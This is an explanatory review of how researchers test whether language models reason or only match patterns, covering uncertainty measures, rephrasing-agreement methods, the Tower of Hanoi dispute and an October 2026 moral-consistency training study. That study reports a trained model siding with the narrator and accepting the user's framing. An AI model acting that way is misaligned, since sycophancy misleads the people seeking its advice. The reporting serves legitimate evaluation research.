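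The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes the task as telling a robust model from a "spurious" one. The hidden test should have about 240 cases, from 30 problems and at least eight models. But entrants could also score well by recognising which model they have been given, because their practice data include every type of model in the test. If one model is usually the fragile one, entrants who recognise it can guess many of the answers. The organisers intend to report accuracy for each model separately, which would reveal this. They planned an online leaderboard to show entrants' scores on the hidden test before the final results, which they scheduled for 1 December 2026.

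### Uncertainty over the course of a solution

The better of the two baselines is based on the work of Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. Most measures based on token probabilities average over the whole response, and in Mondorf and colleagues' search for hard versions of school problems, two such averages barely predicted which solutions would fail. Grünefeld and colleagues instead follow the uncertainty from token to token, in three ways:

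- **Spread:** the entropy of the probabilities for the next token, which is high when many tokens are possible.
- **Commitment:** p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98.
- **Dependence on training:** how much a small change to the model's parameters would alter the probability. The researchers treat a low value as a sign that training supports the choice well.

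They calculate each measure once for the next token and once for the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves per solution. For each curve they record the average near the start, middle and end, the slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier then uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

On GSM8K's school word problems, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, so for some models it was close to chance. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K, but this may provide little early warning, because a model that doesn't reason at length can finish a school problem in about 300 tokens.

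Uncertainty about the next token was generally higher throughout incorrect solutions than correct ones, and it usually fell less as the solution went on. But wrong answers depended less on small changes to the parameters than right answers did. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the models took poorly supported steps towards answers that resembled their training data. A model that reverts to a familiar solution would produce this pattern, but the measure of dependence is approximate and the explanation is a guess.

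They also looked at one pair of problems from GSM-Symbolic that differed only in a name and the size of a die. The task was to say how much more likely one event was than another. Both times, Qwen 3 correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%, and considered answering with either their difference or their ratio. It chose the difference in one problem, correctly answering 25%, but chose the ratio in the other and answered 200%. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average as it settled on the ratio.

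A user with only that second solution would have struggled to find the error from the peak, because both solutions had many other peaks, the largest at the opening and at the heading of the final answer. The question is also ambiguous, so the peak may reflect reasonable doubt about what was being asked.

These experiments predict whether an answer is right, not whether the method transfers. A test of transfer would compare the curves of robust and fragile solutions using only correct ones, as the competition's baseline does. It would also need to control for length. *U-Space* (2026) inserted longer and longer strings of counting before an unchanged answer, and some uncertainty scores rose while others fell because they combined the tokens differently. A fragile solution could therefore look more or less uncertain just because it is longer, depending on the score.

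### Using agreement as the confidence

A tester can also estimate confidence by changing the question and comparing the answers. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rephrased a question several times and measured how closely the new answers matched the original one. In the paper's example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, and it gave the wrong answer, "No", a probability of 92%. Four rephrasings produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", so the confidence in the original answer fell to 50%.

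SPUQ reduced calibration error by about half on average, though on models that are now old. Most of the benefit came with the first five or so rephrasings. The method could also make the model's choice of tokens more random, which improved calibration too, so some of the gain may have come from the added randomness rather than the rephrasing.

In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) varied the explanation instead of the question. Their method samples several explanations and asks the model how probable it is that each one follows from the question. It then measures how probable each answer is after each explanation, and averages these probabilities using the first set of figures as weights. Suppose three explanations for the pen problem get weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answer 81 has a probability of 95%, 90% and 10% after them. The confidence in 81 is

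(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.79

A plain average would be 0.65, so the weights reduce the influence of an explanation that fits the question badly. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this method separated right answers from wrong ones better on average than the other methods tested, especially on complex questions. But the same model writes and rates the explanations, so it may rate a mistaken explanation highly.

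Later work has kept the idea. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), for example, uses ten versions of each question, including the original. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) used four models to compare 24 methods that need only a model's output, and found that none was best everywhere. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, and so did methods that combine several signals, a group in which they include DINCO.

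*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of fragile solutions. The researchers gave open models seven rewordings of each competition problem and counted how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers agreed. Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E for the original wording of a problem about complex numbers. On the rewordings, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), a score of 0.19, so the correct answer was not stable under rewording.

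Even among problems that a model solved, its answers to different rewordings disagreed more on those that other models failed. The other models' failure rate had a correlation of 0.42 with this disagreement on one set of problems and 0.55 on the other, compared with only 0.15 and 0.13 for average token entropy. Agreement between rewordings therefore provides information about a correct answer that average token entropy mostly doesn't provide. But solution length correlated slightly more strongly with the failure rate (0.48 and 0.59) and needs no extra runs. The failure rate is also only a stand-in for whether this model would fail the same problem with new numbers.

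If a tester measures confidence by how often the model gives the same answer across rewordings of a question, the tester can't use those same rewordings to test that measure. Confidence measured this way falls by definition whenever a rewording changes the answer. A fair test would estimate confidence from rewordings and then check whether it predicts failures when the numbers in the question change.

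### The same wrong answer every time

All these methods fail when a model makes the same mistake each time. If it counts returned items as sold, it will answer 96 for pens, pencils and lemons, as long as the numbers stay the same, and its agreement will be 100%. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this on the logic puzzles of Es-sebbani and colleagues, where it labeled almost every set of rules as possible.

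A model should therefore not be 100% confident just because its answers fully agree. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its answers agree fully on 80% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Full agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7 and should raise confidence from 70% to 86%. On a subject full of common misconceptions, its answers might also agree fully on 80% of the questions it gets wrong. The ratio would then be 1, and full agreement would be no evidence that the answer was right.

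Measured confidence also depends on which answers the tester compares. In another example from Bao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option for an easy algebra problem but the right one for all seven rewordings. The answers to the rewordings agreed perfectly with one another, but comparing each of them with the original answer, as SPUQ does, would have given a confidence of zero.

### Evidence on frontier models

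Direct evidence on frontier models is missing. Štefánik and colleagues give examples of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failing changed problems, but they don't report the models' confidence in those examples, and their baseline results cover only one small model. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on open models and used a GPT-5 model only as a stronger model to hand questions to.

The closest recent result comes from *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested the effect of social pressure on models that read images as well as text. It recorded their stated confidence before and after they saw other models' answers. Their answers changed a great deal between conditions, but no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average went from 0.982 to 0.978 in one condition, though only 918 of 1,658 cases had confidence recorded both before and after.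 A model can reasonably report the same confidence in a new answer as in its old one, but if a few bare assertions changed an answer it had given with 98% confidence, that initial confidence was probably too high.

The missing experiment can be run entirely through a chat window. With 200 templates, each supplying an original problem and ten changed versions, a tester would need 2,200 answers and 200 confidence figures. But the best models fail few changed versions of ordinary problems. If 30 of the 200 solutions were fragile, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to distinguish it from chance. Finding even 30 might require olympiad problems or a search for the hardest versions, like the one by Mondorf and colleagues.

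## What passing or failing says about pattern matching

Whether a test result can show that a model reasons, or that it only matches patterns, depends on what those terms mean. Critics often conclude that a model was only matching patterns if it fails a changed version of a problem, and others conclude that it reasons if it passes.

Pattern matching here means reusing a stored solution because the problem looks like one the model has seen. Reasoning means carrying out a procedure on the relevant quantities, however the problem presents them. A model could answer 81 to the pen problem because it reuses the solution to a story it has seen about 12 boxes of 8 pens, or because it multiplies the boxes by the pens in each box and subtracts the returns. A tester can tell these apart by changing the problem. If the numbers change, a model that reuses the stored answer will still answer 81. If the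 shop resells some of the returned pens, a model that reuses the stored method will leave out the extra step. A model that follows the right procedure should get both versions right, apart from slips.

Both terms describe how a model produced a particular answer, and one answer can involve both. Most people remember that 12 × 8 is 96 but have to work out 96 − 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly combined new reasoning with a remembered count in the round-table problem from *MATH-Perturb*.

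People also reason worse on unfamiliar content, as belief bias and the difficulty of sums in base 9 suggest. They can still reason, so a similar drop in a model's performance doesn't prove that the model can't.

### The argument from failure

The inference from a failed test to pattern matching has five premises:

1. The model solved the original problem and failed the changed version.
2. The same method solves both.
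3. The model can read the changed version and carry out every step of the method.
4. The drop in accuracy is too large to be chance.
5. A model that used the method on the original would use it again on the changed version.

If all five are true, the original answer probably didn't come from the method. But each of the last four can be false. An "irrelevant" clause can change the question, scrambled text or larger numbers can make a model fail even if it knows the method, and a small drop can be due to chance. A model may also know several methods and use a worse one the second time, in which case its first answer still came from reasoning.

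Failing a changed version is stronger evidence of recall when a model using the method would rarely fail it. Suppose a model that used the method would fail 10% of the changed versions through slips, and a model that recalled the answer would fail 80%. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of recall and should raise a 50% prior probability of recall to 89%. If the changed version is so long or garbled that a model using the method would fail 60% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.3 and the probability should rise only to 57%.

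### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, made this kind of argument famous. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that a tester can enlarge without changing the rules. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. The same method works for any number of disks.

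Claude solved the puzzle almost perfectly with 5 disks, but the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at 7 or 8 disks and then reached about zero. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning text, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

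Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. His most damaging point was that some versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat, were impossible because there were too many pairs for a boat that held three people. Failing those versions is therefore no evidence about reasoning.

He also argues that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At 10 tokens a move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude could write. But the solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,550, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests instead that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That doesn't fit the errors Shojaee and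 colleagues describe in a revised version of their paper. With 8 disks, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40, whereas a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they mostly wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and the result is weak evidence of reasoning anyway, because the program is a standard exercise that a model could have recalled. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as later saying he had intended the comment as satire, but the River Crossing error was real.

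Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones from the revised paper. They point out that the models mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four. This requires little planning, because two pairs can row over, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three, where there are few valid solutions.

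In the same study, Gemini attempted the Tower of Hanoi in short batches of moves, with each prompt starting from the position the last batch had reached. It still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. Limits on answer length therefore don't explain the Hanoi collapse, although they would have affected the largest puzzles.

### The case for ordinary error

A model can follow the right method and still fail a long puzzle because it has many chances to make a mistake. If each move has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the model will complete the 1,023 moves for 10 disks only about 36% of the time.

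Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more realistic version of this idea. They propose that models give a little attention to irrelevant earlier tokens, and that the resulting errors build up until a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and two other numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other is the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

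accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

With a hypothetical noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The model uses the same method and noise rate throughout, even though the drop looks like a collapse of reasoning.

They tested the full formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. Since the models only had to apply the rule, they argue that accumulated error caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning.

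A good fit is only moderate evidence for this mechanism, because many explanations predict that accuracy falls with length. The formula fitted about as well when the researchers assumed errors build up more slowly. Their attempt to reduce the errors provides stronger evidence. In multiplication, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place and should help the model attend to the right digits. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

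Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. But this method removes only the randomness in choosing tokens. If attention errors have already made a wrong token the most probable one, the model will choose it every time.

Ordinary errors should also become rarer as models improve, and several results fit this. Irrelevant sentences reduced o4-mini's performance far less than GPT-4o mini's, and scrambled text reduced GPT-5.4's performance far less than that of the small open models. Better engineering can reduce errors too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, built around a language model, that completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake, though much of that success came from the system around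 the model.

### The case for missing reasoning

People who think brittle models lack reasoning can point out that random noise doesn't explain how the models fail. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one Hanoi move at a time and see the new position before choosing the next. This should have made it easier to keep track of the disks, but it didn't delay the collapse in the model's performance. As the puzzle grew, the model's choices moved further from both the best moves and random ones. This suggests the model had fixed habits that happened to work on some puzzles and not others.

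*LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a wrong move from writing down the wrong position afterwards. In Checkers Jumping, where the solver swaps two rows of coloured pieces, most errors were in writing down the position, apparently because the model miscopied long runs of identical symbols, which is close to a typing error. But in the Tower of Hanoi, most errors came from choosing the wrong move, which is harder to dismiss.

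Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at inconsistent points. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It could complete the 31 moves for 5 disks but not the 11 moves of River Crossing with three pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models did better on puzzles with a familiar template, such as the Tower of Hanoi, than on those with many interacting constraints. Models could describe the rules of Sudoku correctly and then put the same number twice in one row. But puzzles with many interacting constraints may also be harder at each step, so familiarity isn't the only possible explanation.

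The two sides disagree most directly about how to interpret models' failures when the prompt contains the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model that can't carry out given steps is seriously limited in following logic. Raju and Netrapalli draw the opposite conclusion, because a model that has been told every step doesn't need to reason. The definition used here counts an unreliable procedure as a procedure, so failures of execution alone don't show pattern matching, though they are a reason to have low confidence in the model's answers to long problems.

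A better test would keep the number of steps the same and change only how familiar the puzzle looks. A tester could give a model the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, and then the same puzzle retold as a story about crates in three warehouse bays. If noise causes the failures, accuracy should be about the same on both, and repeated attempts should go wrong at different moves. A model that relies on a stored solution should do better on the familiar version, and may make the same wrong move each time. Finding where current models start to fail would also be useful, because the models in this dispute date from 2025.

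### The argument from success

A model that solves a problem and all its changed versions may be reasoning. A solution tied to the original's names and numbers would probably fail on at least some versions, so solving them all suggests that the model used a procedure that doesn't depend on those details.

This reasoning is sound, but only for the features that the tester changed. A model that has trained on hundreds of pen problems may have learned to compute B × P − R whenever a story mentions boxes and returns. That is a real procedure that works with any numbers, but it gives the wrong answer when the shop resells some of the pens. Training on changed versions, as Mondorf and colleagues did, can make a model more useful, but it also makes a high score on those versions weaker evidence that the model would handle a different kind of change.

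A model can also pass because it makes the same mistake every time. In arithmetic, testers can catch this by checking the model's answers against known ones, but moral questions often have no answer key, so testers may rely on consistency instead.

### Consistency without better judgement

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind showed in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. Their hypothesis was that a model that argues better will also judge better. They had a language model extract moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that each dilemma forced a choice between two duties. They combined the 156 dilemmas that passed with five ethical theories to make 780 prompts.

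For each prompt, Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight arguments from the assigned theory. The same model then compared every pair for quality in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won most often and penalized length. It acted directly on the visible answers but not on the reasoning text before them.

The model was a reasonable judge of arguments to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it chose the one that human raters preferred 78.5% of the time, leaving aside the third of the pairs on which it gave no consistent preference. The researchers then tested its moral judgement on three sets of questions that it hadn't trained on. They also tried giving the untrained model four carefully chosen examples in the prompt:

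| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

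Training more than halved the flips, which come from 680 ambiguous dilemmas. The next three rows come from 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice. Training barely reduced how often the model took the narrator's side from both perspectives, which is a form of sycophancy. The 3.1-point fall on fables is small, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points, so it probably isn't due to chance in the choice of fables.

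A moral verdict should not depend on the order of the options or on who tells the story, so changing either one is a test of invariance. Training made the model's verdicts less sensitive to order but had almost no effect on their sensitivity to who tells the story. The improvement with order did not extend to comparing pairs of arguments, where the trained model's preference flipped with the order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

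After training, the model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and the training reward favoured these words of obligation more than any other feature of style. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns the easiest way to reach one, which is to accept the premises in the prompt. The four examples had a similar effect. They produced the fewest flips, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

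The researchers repeated the training with artificial dilemmas, and again with the reward also applied to the reasoning text. Both models became about as consistent as the first and were somewhat more sycophantic. But each version ran only once, on one small model that judged its own outputs, so a larger model or a separate judge might give different results. The main finding doesn't depend on an AI judge, since the flips, the sycophancy and the fable scores can all be counted directly.

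### Evidence from inside the process

In most tests, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) instead trained models to reason in different ways and compared how they failed. They treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as ends of a spectrum. At the step-by-step end, each new token depends only on the last few, as when someone simplifies an equation line by line. At the pattern-recognition end, it depends on patterns across the whole text.

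They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy wrote each operation followed by the new equation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" and then −4(2x + 13) = −132. Another listed the operations without the equations in between. The other copies wrote the equation once every two to seven operations.

The copy of the model that wrote every equation got 97.3% of answers right. The copy that listed operations without any equations got 58.7%, barely better than the 56.4% for a copy trained to answer without any reasoning text. Without the equations, 16.6% of the right answers came after incorrect steps, which almost never happened when the model wrote every equation.

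The researchers then disturbed the reasoning by replacing some of the model's operations with random ones, such as "add 5 to both sides". The correct answer stayed the same, but a model working step by step had to notice the extra operation and undo it:

| Chance of replacing each operation | Right answers, every equation written | Right answers, no equations written |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 333 | 473 |
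| 30% | 190 | 428 |

The model that reasoned step by step was therefore more fragile. It used whatever equation it had just written, so an error in one line carried over to the next. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the model tended to solve that equation instead. The other model gave more correct answers when the researchers altered its reasoning text, because its answers depended less on that text.

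This is a problem for both arguments. A tester who saw only the scores under disturbance might have concluded that the fragile model was matching patterns and the robust one was reasoning, when the reverse was true. But the disturbances changed the reasoning text, not the question, so the result doesn't directly explain why models fail when names or numbers change. The researchers' definition also differs from the one used here, because a model could work line by line and still take each line from a memorised solution.

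Their other experiments suggest that models can combine familiar steps into solutions they haven't seen. On artificial sequences, small models trained on as little as one path in a hundred billion learned to produce more than 95% of the possible paths. Most of the complete paths were new to the models, though every step had appeared in training. Such a model most likely used both memory and reasoning, memorising the steps and working out how to join them.

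Larger models also seem to rely heavily on their recent steps. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B to the question and the last 70 tokens of its reasoning on GSM8K's school math problems, where correct solutions average about a thousand tokens. The model kept 75% of its usual accuracy. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, its accuracy fell to zero. This is consistent with the model working step by step, although random tokens also break up the sentences it needs to continue writing at all.
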